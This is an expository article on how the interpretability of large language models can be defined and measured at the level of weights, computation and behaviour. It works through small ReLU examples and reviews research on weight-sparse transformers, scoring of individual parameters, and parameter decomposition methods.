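# Parametric, functional and behavioural interpretability of large language models: definitions and measurement

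## What it means to interpret a model's weights, its computation and its behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, billions of them in current models, until the predictions are good, but it does not show what the individual numbers do. Interpretability researchers try to explain this. Some study the numbers themselves, some study the computation the network performs with them on a given text, and some study only the outputs, and they disagree about what would count as success.

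### Inside a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. To generate text, it computes a probability distribution over the next word, draws one word from it, adds that word to the text and repeats the process (Jumelet, 2024, *Finding Structure in Language Models*).

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same for every text the model receives. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular text. In a transformer, the dominant design, every token position has a long list of activations called the residual stream, which each layer updates. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer's update as the old list, plus the output of an attention module, plus the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from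 other positions in the text. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second table. In the original transformer, this function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The values between the two tables are the MLP's hidden units, or neurons.

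The model's predictions are usually measured by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given probability one half has a loss of 0.69 and a token given one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, so lower is better. Researchers also use the loss in ablation experiments, in which they remove a weight or an activation, by setting it to zero or to its average, and see how far the loss rises or what else changes.

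The label "blue" seems fair for a neuron if its activation is high whenever the text contains the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if increasing that activation makes blue-related output more likely. Many neurons, however, respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated, so researchers have turned to features, which are patterns of activation that represent some property of the input and may spread over many neurons.

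The leading explanation for neurons with mixed responses is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart, with the first along the first neuron's axis. Applying ReLU to the dot product of the activations and a feature's direction gives a reading for that feature. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the two negative values to 0. When two features are present at strength 1, each reads only ½. The scheme therefore works as long as features seldom occur together, but the first neuron contributes to representing all three. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed responses can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

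A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, with their connections, that carries out a given task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads. After the sequence ABABA, some attention heads search for an earlier A and others attend to the token that followed it, which lets the model predict B.

### A word without an agreed meaning

The dispute over what "interpretability" means goes back at least to Lipton (2016). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* observed that authors kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, which "has no formal technical meaning", and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. Post-hoc explanations, such as a verbal justification or a map of the important pixels, can be informative without showing how a model works. Transparency does concern how a model works, and Lipton divided it into three notions: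 that a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, that each part, down to the single parameter, has an intuitive explanation, and that the training algorithm has known properties. A model can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, each node of a decision tree can have a plain-text label even if the tree is too deep for a person to follow as a whole. Lipton therefore refused to call even trees and linear models inherently interpretable.

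Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also found "little consensus" on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. Much of the evaluation they reviewed relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain, or to present in understandable terms, to a human. They acknowledged that this leaves open what an explanation is, and proposed using experiments with people to fill that gap. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes both papers as responses to the same lack of consensus and rigour.

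Ten years later, papers still defined interpretability differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "interpretability" for how models operate in general and "explainability" for why a model produced a specific output. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) bases its definition on a model's inner workings but also counts access to the model, release of its code and documentation of its training. Under that definition, publishing a model's code would make the model more interpretable even if nobody understood it any better.

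### Three working definitions

Given this disorder, the safest course is to fix three narrower terms and keep to them.

*Parametric interpretability* is the extent to which one can briefly describe what a model's weights do, individually or in groups, and have those descriptions hold on new text.

*Functional interpretability* is how far a simpler account can match the intermediate quantities and steps of a model's computation and survive intervention.

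*Behavioural interpretability* is how far an observer who does not look inside can predict what a model will output on new inputs.

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should prefer "are" to "is". If an observer who has seen the model choose verbs in many such sentences can correctly predict its choice in the next one, that is evidence of behavioural interpretability. A functional account would claim that the model computes that the subject is plural, retains this information past the distracting noun "cabinet", and uses it to choose the verb. To test the account, an experimenter changes the activation that supposedly encodes "plural" to its singular value and checks whether the model now prefers "is". A parametric claim would identify certain weights as the ones that write a noun's grammatical number into the residual stream, and it would have to hold for nouns that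 were not used to develop it.

The functional definition includes the words "survive intervention" because, as Jumelet explains, a model may not use information that is present in its activations. For example, researchers can often train a small classifier to read grammatical number from the activations, but its success shows only that the information is there.

This vocabulary is not standard, and a two-way division is more common. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input–output pairs, and mechanistic interpretability as the study of its internal computations, including both the activations and the parameters that produce them. Their "mechanistic" therefore covers both the parametric and the functional. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses of the word: research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network, any research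 that looks inside a network, any work from one particular community, and the whole field. The first use excludes tests on inputs and outputs alone. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he and his colleagues set out to explain neurons in terms of their weights, which is a parametric aim in the terms used here.

Another difference is that Barez and colleagues define kinds of study, whereas the three definitions above describe degrees of success. If nobody can predict a model's next output, the model has low behavioural interpretability, even if researchers have run behavioural studies on it for years.

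Here "functional" refers to the job a part does inside the model, roughly as a physiologist speaks of the function of a valve. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses the mathematical sense, in which a function is a map from inputs to outputs. It treats the input–output map as a complete "functional description" of a language model, and holds that interpretability also requires the underlying computation. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the word in a third sense. Their "functionally-grounded" evaluation means scoring explanations by a formal proxy, without human subjects, and the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability* shortens the term to "function level evaluation".

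### A worked example: the absolute value

Very small networks are enough to pull the three dimensions apart. Let the input be a single number x, and let a network with two hidden units compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The weights into the two units are 1 and −1, and both weights out of them are 1. The units give 3 and 0 for x = 3, and 0 and 3 for x = −3. Their sum is always the absolute value of x.

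Now swap the units. The incoming weights become −1 and 1, so a description of the first unit as "the one that passes positive numbers" turns false, although the network goes through the same steps as before. Rescaling has a similar effect. Since ReLU(2x) equals 2 ReLU(x), one can double the weight into a unit, halve the weight out of it, and leave the result untouched. Any positive factor will do in place of 2, so infinitely many weight settings carry out this one computation, a freedom that bears on whether a model has one correct internal explanation. (The activation of the rescaled unit does change, so "the same computation" has to mean the same up to a choice of scale.)

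A second network reaches the same answers by another route:

x + 2 ReLU(−x).

The second network has one hidden unit and a path that carries x directly to the output, much as the residual stream carries a layer's input past the layer. For −3 it computes −3 + 6 = 3. Its output matches the first network's for every number, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. But the first network processes positive and negative numbers in separate channels, while the second passes every number through and corrects the negative ones.

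A third network merely memorises the answers for the integers from −3 to 3. ReLUs can do this with narrow spikes. The expression

2 ReLU(x − k + ½) − 4 ReLU(x − k) + 2 ReLU(x − k − ½)

equals 1 at x = k, falls to 0 half a step away on either side, and stays at 0 from there on. Multiply the spike at each integer k by the absolute value of k, add the results, and the network has the right answer for all seven integers. For 4, or for 2.5, it returns 0.

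| Network | Output for −2 | Output for 4 | Output for −2 after ablating the hidden units that supply the answer for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with units swapped or rescaled | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| x + 2 ReLU(−x) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Memorised answers for −3 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All the networks have the same result in the first column. In the second, the memoriser differs from the others, but only because the test went beyond the seven integers. The ablation in the last column gives a different result for each of the three computations, on an input that all the intact networks get right. The two weight settings in the first two rows have the same ablation result, as they should, because they carry out the same steps.

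The memoriser's behaviour can still be predicted from the right examples. An observer who has seen its outputs for only the seven integers will guess "absolute value" and be wrong about 4. An observer who has also seen its outputs for a few numbers further out, such as 4, 10 and −20, will predict zero for anything well outside the memorised range and be right every time. Barez and colleagues raise the corresponding worry about language models, that two models can match on a test set while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

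### Marr's levels of analysis

The threefold division resembles a much older one from the study of the brain, David Marr's proposal that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels. As Davies and Khakzar summarise it in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the computational level describes the system's goal as a desired transformation of inputs into outputs, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that achieve it, and the implementation level describes how a physical or software medium realises those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates this with a cash register, which computes addition and can carry out the steps with either mechanical parts or silicon circuits.

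Behaviour then corresponds to the computational level, the functional account to the algorithmic level, and the weights to the implementation level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, explicitly makes the first two of these matches but divides implementation into three further levels. Others classify the same research differently. Jumelet also places behavioural tests at the computational level, but places mechanistic work, including circuits, at the implementation level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability and the study of prompts as meeting at the algorithmic level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) claims only that the levels "roughly" sort research on explaining models, which is about as much as the comparison supports.

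One weakness of the comparison with Marr's levels is that his computational level concerns the goal, whereas a forecast of outputs can be accurate without mentioning one. If the designer of the small networks above wanted them to compute absolute values, then they all share a computational-level description, and the memoriser simply does the task poorly. Its behavioural description, however, is different from that of the other networks.

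Weights also fit the implementation level poorly, because they are not a physical material like brass or silicon, and the same weights can run on different chips. They count as implementation only under a broad definition, such as the one in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), which allows a system's implementation to be physical or in software. The weights also determine the algorithm, because a trained network has no separate program. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly finds that neural networks blur the distinction between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

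Davies and Khakzar add that a functional account, at the middle level, has to explain what a trained network's activations represent and what its multiplications accomplish. Describing the representations as lists of activations and the algorithm as a sequence of multiplications is uninformative, because that description is true of every network.

### What any measure has to fix

To measure interpretability under any of the three definitions, a researcher must choose the unit to explain, the form of the description, the test, the inputs and the observer. Changing any of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same.

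The unit of interpretation may be one weight, one neuron, a feature, a circuit or the whole model. Small units are easy to list but may mean little alone. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Describing that weight correctly therefore requires knowing which other variables the model includes.

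A description can be a sentence, a formula, a program or a set of examples, and its length matters as much as its kind. A complete list of a model's weights describes the model perfectly but doesn't help anyone understand it, so the working definitions require a description that is "short" or "simpler". Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that researchers report what the basic chunks of an explanation are, how many it contains and how they combine. For the memorising network, a table of seven entries plus "zero for every other whole number" is longer than "absolute value" but much more accurate.

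A weak test of a description checks whether it fits activations already recorded, and a stronger one checks whether it predicts the effect of an ablation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose tests with people. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what change would produce a different output. An explanation could do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

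The memoriser shows how much the choice of inputs matters, because it looks like an absolute-value network on seven integers but not on other inputs. Researchers usually test an explanation on held-out data, which is text that was not used to produce the explanation. They must also decide whether the explanation should cover one decision or the model's behaviour in general, because a person refused a loan and a scientist looking for broad patterns need different explanations.

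Measures of interpretability can easily overlook the person doing the interpreting. Lipton conceded that the "reasonable" time for a person to work through a model is subjective, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expected expertise and time pressure to change which explanations help. Scoring by formula involves no observer at all. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the property in question. Without that validation, a high score shows that a description is sparse or compact, but not that anyone can use it.

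Even with all five settled, it can be unclear whether a score applies to the explanation, the method that produced it, or the model. Each test evaluates one explanation of one model. A method can be scored by averaging the results over the explanations it produces. Scoring the model would require the result for the best explanation of the permitted form and length. Nobody can search through all of these explanations, so a good one shows only that the model is at least that interpretable. A bad result may mean that no good explanation exists or that the method missed one. For example, a method that could only fit straight lines would do badly on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), even though this network computes the absolute value of x.

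Claims about models are easily confused with claims about methods in the literature. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) notes that some authors treat interpretability as an inherent attribute of a model and that others do not accept this. Davies and Khakzar avoid the confusion by using "interpretation" for the work researchers do on an opaque network, which they distinguish from a network being interpretable in itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the field to move away from vague claims about how interpretable a particular model is. Comparisons between models also call for caution, because when a method yields better explanations for model A than for model B, A may be more interpretable or the method may suit it better.

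## Whether individual weights can be understood

The weights contain everything a model has learned. They are the same for every text and, together with the architecture, determine how the model responds to any input, including inputs nobody has tested. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared them to the instructions in a compiled program and called them the fundamental thing to understand. They noted that neuroscientists would greatly value comparable data. A map of which neurons connect in a brain does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits its target, or how strongly. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can look up both.

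For example, someone who reads the weights of the network that memorised the absolute values of seven integers will find seven separate spikes, and can work out that it returns 0 for 4 without running it on 4. Records of outputs or activations cover only the inputs that researchers ran, so they cannot establish what the network does on others.

### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

Voss and colleagues met three obstacles to understanding individual weights in image models. A weight of 0.7 between two neurons can't be interpreted without knowing what both neurons respond to. The neurons whose relationship matters may also be several layers apart, so that no single weight connects them. Finally, a network has too many weights to examine each one. Voss and colleagues usually examined only the largest, without knowing how much the many small weights contributed to the computation.

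Superposition makes even the largest weights a poor guide to what a model has learned. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Multiplying the table that writes tokens into the residual stream by the table that reads predictions out of it gives a "virtual weight" for every pair of tokens. This weight measures how much the presence of one token directly raises or lowers the model's score for the other as the next token. The nearly 17 million pairs all share the same 256 numbers, so training cannot set each virtual weight separately, and some become large by accident.

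For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The study calls such connections interference weights, and found both helpful and harmful virtual weights of every size. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01.

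To tell whether a virtual weight helped or harmed the model, the researchers had to remove it and measure the loss over a lot of text. This weakens the argument for starting from the weights, because a weight's importance depends on the text even though the weight itself does not. For example, nobody could have identified "utions" as an accident without knowing what usually follows "IN".

### Training a model with very few weights

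Researchers can look for better units inside an ordinary model, such as learned weight components, or they can train a model whose weights are easier to read. Voss and colleagues had hoped that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, would help by eliminating small weights. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse transformers to predict Python code.

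After every training step, the researchers kept the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. All weights were non-zero at the start, and the number allowed to be non-zero fell gradually over roughly the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about 1 non-zero weight in 1,000. A weight set to zero could become non-zero again later, because training kept computing updates for it. The researchers also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be non-zero where parts of the model read, write or process information. They left one component dense, a table of which tokens tend to follow which, so that the few remaining weights did not have to store these simple statistics.

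A neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from only a few channels of the residual stream (positions in its list of numbers) and write to only a few. This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels. Weight sparsity also deals with interference directly. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, about the same line of work, describes it as a straightforward way to make sure that interactions are few and that none of them are interference weights.

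To measure whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each requiring a choice between two completions. In one, the model must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must continue a variable with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They treated the model as a network in which each node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Each non-zero weight between two nodes is an edge. To prune the network, they trained an on–off switch for each node, penalising both task errors and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activation over the training text. The target task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about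 0.86 for the right token.

The main score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks, and lower is better. Using the geometric mean keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss on its training text. When the researchers removed only the sparse model's circuit for a task and left the rest of the model intact, performance on that task fell severely. The circuit is therefore necessary for the task, and it is also sufficient, at least when everything else is held at its average.

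Part of the difference in size, however, arises because the score includes edges that may not matter. In a dense model, hardly any weight is exactly zero, so ten residual channels that feed ten neurons have 100 edges between them, whether or not all 100 matter. The pruning program removes only nodes, so it cannot drop a useless edge between two nodes that it keeps. A sparse model may have only a handful of edges between the same number of nodes. Fewer edges do make a circuit easier to trace, but Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they also interpreted three circuits by hand.

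### The string-closing circuit

The clearest of the three closes strings. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a quotation mark is present. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
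2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type from that position. A positive value makes the model predict a closing double quotation mark and a negative value a single one.

This account is functional as well as parametric, because it identifies both the intermediate quantities and the weights that connect them. Gao and colleagues tested parts of it by intervention. They claim, for instance, that the attention head searches for a quotation mark in the same way at every position. Fixing the head's search signal at a constant value throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026, so the claim is a simplification. Setting the signal to zero raised the loss much more, by 0.000147.

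The account is less complete outside this task. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model. Closing strings uses 9 of them, and the other 32 could matter on other text. When the researchers checked the nodes across the whole training distribution, only some kept a single meaning.

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple. Each took one researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand. Two were harder than the string circuit. The one that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string has 100 edges to the rest of the model, and the one that counts nested brackets has several hundred even in its simplified form. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace either of these without examples of the task as a guide. They were optimistic that this would be possible for the string circuit, which comes closest to the original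 hope of reading a network like a program.

Researchers still dispute whether the pruned circuits match what the full model does. Holding the unused nodes at their averages is a fairly weak test. A stricter test replaces them with values from other texts, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated their main results but presented evidence that the circuits differ from the model's "true computations". If so, a researcher could understand a circuit perfectly and still misunderstand how the model works.

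### What sparsity costs

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of non-zero weights constant improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller, since these weights could be placed in more ways and each neuron had fewer of them. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

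Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. Better training methods could remove some of the inefficiency, but the researchers do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. They also had not managed to scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

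The results could still be useful if dense models contain similar circuits. To look for them, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's channel for quotation type to "single", and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results suggest that the dense model stores related information, but two hand-picked channels are weak evidence of how much of a dense model a sparse one could explain.

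### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit explains weights only in relation to a task chosen in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether a single weight has a short description that holds across all the text a model was trained on. Their standard, which Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) quote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, is whether one can write a small program that correctly predicts when the weight matters.

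The automatic procedure runs the model twice on the same text, once intact and once with the chosen weight set to zero, and measures how much the two next-token distributions differ at each position. It collects the positions that make up 90% of the total difference and passes them, with up to eight tokens of context on either side, to a large language model. The language model writes a short Python function that returns true or false for any position, for example by testing whether the current token is "import" or "from". It makes 100 attempts, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score.

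To score a description, the procedure needs four values of the cross-entropy loss:

- A, the loss of the intact model;
- B, the loss with the weight removed everywhere;
- C, the loss with the weight restored only where the description applies;
- D, the loss with the weight restored only where the description does not apply.

The formulas are then

recovery = 1 − (C − A) / (B − A)

inverse = 1 − (D − A) / (B − A)

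score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. With the weight restored only where the description applies, the loss is 2.001 and recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9, so the description covers 90% of the weight's effect. With the weight restored only elsewhere, the loss is 2.009 and the inverse recovery is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75, so this one would pass.

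The description "always" gets a perfect score of 1, although it gives no information about the weight. Restoring the weight wherever "always" applies gives back the intact model, with a loss of 2.000 and a recovery of 1. There are no other positions at which to restore it, so the loss for the inverse test stays at 2.010 and the inverse is 0. To exclude such cases, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any description that applies to more than half of the positions in the text.

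The inverse is presented as a protection against descriptions that are too broad, but the description "always" has the best possible inverse, so the protection has to come from the 50% cap. The inverse also usually adds little information to the recovery. If removing the weight at one position affects only the prediction at that position, then C − A is the damage outside the description and D − A is the damage inside it. These add up to B − A, so recovery and inverse add up to 1, and the two halves of the score are the same number. The halves can differ when a change at one position affects later predictions. In the published examples, recovery and inverse still add up to nearly 1, with pairs such as 0.79 and 0.19, or 0.34 and 0.65.

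The cap also allows descriptions that are much too broad. If a weight matters at 2% of positions, a description that covers 40% of the text still scores 1 if it includes that 2%, because restoring the weight where it has no effect changes nothing. A pass therefore means that a short program has located at least three quarters of the weight's effect on the loss within at most half of the text. That is still hard to achieve by luck, since a description that applied to a random half of the positions would recover about half of the effect and score about 0.5.

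### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to a sample of non-zero weights from four small models. One was a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, trained on Python code, with about 99% of its weights at zero. Two came from Drori and were trained on simple stories. They shared an architecture, but one was dense and the other had about 98% of its weights at zero. The fourth was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

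They cut each model's text into 12 slices. The language model wrote its descriptions from the first slice. They used a second slice for a single test on new text and the other ten to calculate what they call the robust rate. To count towards this rate, a weight's average score had to be at least 0.75 and clearly above what they would expect of an uninterpretable weight, given how much its score varied between slices.

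| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes on one new slice | Robust rate over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Held-out text makes the biggest difference for the dense models. With 100 attempts per weight, the language model can often find some pattern that fits one slice. On the slice that produced the descriptions, 12% of Pythia's weights look interpretable, but almost none pass the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also estimated how much of the variation in scores between weights remains when the text changes. It was 85 to 90% in the sparse models and 47% in Pythia, where the score depended about as much on the choice of text as on the weight. The order of the four models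 stayed the same when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the threshold, although the rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions.

The paper's abstract instead reports that 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description of what they are used for. The paper does not explain this count, and it matches none of the columns above. The sparse models' robust rates are 9.6% and 15.0%, and their rates on one new slice are 17.2% and 35.3%. The introduction gives the closest figure, up to 20–30% of the sparse models' non-zero weights with a large effect on the loss. A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates on one new slice. The robust rates are the safest to quote because they have a stated definition and are based on the most text.

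The treatment of zeros can change the impression even more. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave them out of the rates but call them trivially interpretable, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. If the sampled weight tables are as sparse as the whole model, 100,000 positions in the sparse story model's tables contain 2,000 non-zero weights, of which about 190 pass the robust test. Counting the 98,000 zeros raises the share of "explained" parameters to 98%, yet about 1,800 of the 2,000 non-zero weights still lack a description. In the dense story model, more weights pass, about 1,500 of 100,000, but about 98,500 lack a description, so the sparse model's real advantage is that it has far fewer weights left to explain.

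Large effects are easier to describe. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the robust test. Dense models have very few weights with effects this large, and the Pythia sample contained none. This is expected if dense models spread each computation over many weights, so that removing any one of them does little. The dense models may therefore fail because a single weight is the wrong unit for them, and groups of their weights may still be explainable.

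### What the descriptions leave out

Most of the descriptions are simple lookups, such as whether the current token is a digit. Some also check a neighbouring token, such as whether the previous word ends in "-ed". They can still reveal structure that a label for the whole neuron would hide. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "said". It has 86 non-zero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", which might otherwise activate the neuron, and seven respond to commas and full stops. Calling the neuron a "speech-verb detector" is correct but omits the weights that lower its activation on similar verbs. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure, and not all of the 20 passed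 the test. The description of a weight that lowers the activation on "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27.

A weight can also fail because the description language is too limited to express what the weight does. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the Python model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. The language model's best description scored −0.98 when it could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. With access to the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Other weights may depend on meaning or on much earlier text, which these short functions cannot express, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find.

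Even a description with a perfect score identifies only when a weight matters. For example, "the current token is 'import' or 'from'" covers practically all of one weight's effect, but does not specify which predictions the weight changes or whether it makes them more or less likely. For the speech-verb neuron, the researchers learned more by also looking at the sign of each weight and at what the neuron responds to. The score therefore measures one necessary part of parametric interpretability, which requires a description of what the weights do.

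The sample contained only MLP weights, so the rates don't cover attention, which the string-closing circuit needs and which accounts for a large part of what these models do. The new slices also came from the same kind of text as the slice used to write the descriptions. The test therefore cannot show whether a description that holds on more Python code would fail on English prose. Reading the weights was supposed to be more useful than testing for unfamiliar inputs like these.

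## Splitting weights into components and reading them directly

In an ordinary dense model such as Pythia-70m, hardly any single weight has a short description that holds on new text. This can happen even when the computation is simple. Suppose a table of weights connects two inputs to two outputs and does two jobs. Job A adds the sum of the inputs to both outputs. Job B subtracts the second input from the first, then adds the result to the first output and subtracts it from the second output.

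| | Row for output 1 | Row for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Job B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| The model's weights (A + B) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

No single weight in the bottom row reveals either job. Each zero is the sum of a 1 from job A and a −1 from job B, though it looks like a missing connection. Parameter decomposition tries to recover the upper rows from the bottom one. It writes the weights as a sum of components, so several components can contribute to the same weight.

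The same weights also equal (2, 0; 0, 0) plus (0, 0; 0, 2), which treats each input separately. Which split is better depends on the inputs. If the two inputs are always equal or opposite, as in (1, 1) and (1, −1), only one of jobs A and B is active at a time, while both parts of the second split are always active. If only one input is non-zero at a time, only one part of the second split is active, but both A and B are. Decomposition methods therefore run the model on data as well as examining its weights.

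### Three requirements for a good split

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from January 2025, was the first method in this family. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from a company that researches interpretability, lists the three properties that these methods look for:

- The components are faithful, which here means only that they add up to the original weights.
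- They are minimal, so the model needs as few of them as possible on any given input.
- Each component is simple, or as "small" as possible.

Without all three requirements of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity, a useless decomposition could qualify. The whole model as a single component is faithful and minimal but not simple. Splitting the model into individual weights is faithful and simple but not minimal, because most inputs would need a huge number of them. A new set of simple parts that imitated the model's outputs could be minimal and simple, but if the parts did not add up to the model's weights, they would describe a different network.

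The requirements are connected to minimum description length, the principle that the best description of something is the one with the fewest symbols. Describing what a decomposed model does on one token means listing the components it uses and writing out each one. Minimality shortens this description by reducing the number of components listed, and simplicity does so by making each one shorter to write out.

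Goodfire found APD too computationally demanding and too sensitive to its settings to use beyond toy models. Each component had as many parameters as the model itself, so storing 1,000 components took 1,000 times the model's memory. APD also used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component entirely.

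### Random ablations, then adversarial ones

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced both parts. It works on one weight matrix at a time and uses rank-one components, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one component takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

SPD predicts each component's causal importance on each input, from 0 to 1, with a small trained network rather than gradients. A component with importance 1 has to stay, while multiplying one with importance 0 by any number between 0 and 1 should leave the output unchanged. During training, SPD draws these multipliers at random and penalises any change in the output. It also penalises high importance values, which pushes the network to mark as few components as possible as necessary.

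Goodfire tested SPD on toy models whose mechanisms were known. One model stored five features in two dimensions. SPD used one of its 20 available components for each feature and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. It also worked on three-layer networks that APD could not reliably decompose.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire and elsewhere, April 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD changes how the multipliers are chosen by searching for the combination that damages the output most and training against it. This is useful because components can cancel each other out. Suppose one component adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together could make both look unimportant, but removing just one shifts the score by 5.

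Random ablations can miss much of this. With 100 such pairs and random multipliers, the shifts partly cancel and typically total around 20. An adversary can shift the score by 500 by keeping every positive component and removing every negative one. To pass the adversarial test, a decomposition has to mark these components as important or find a split without the cancellation.

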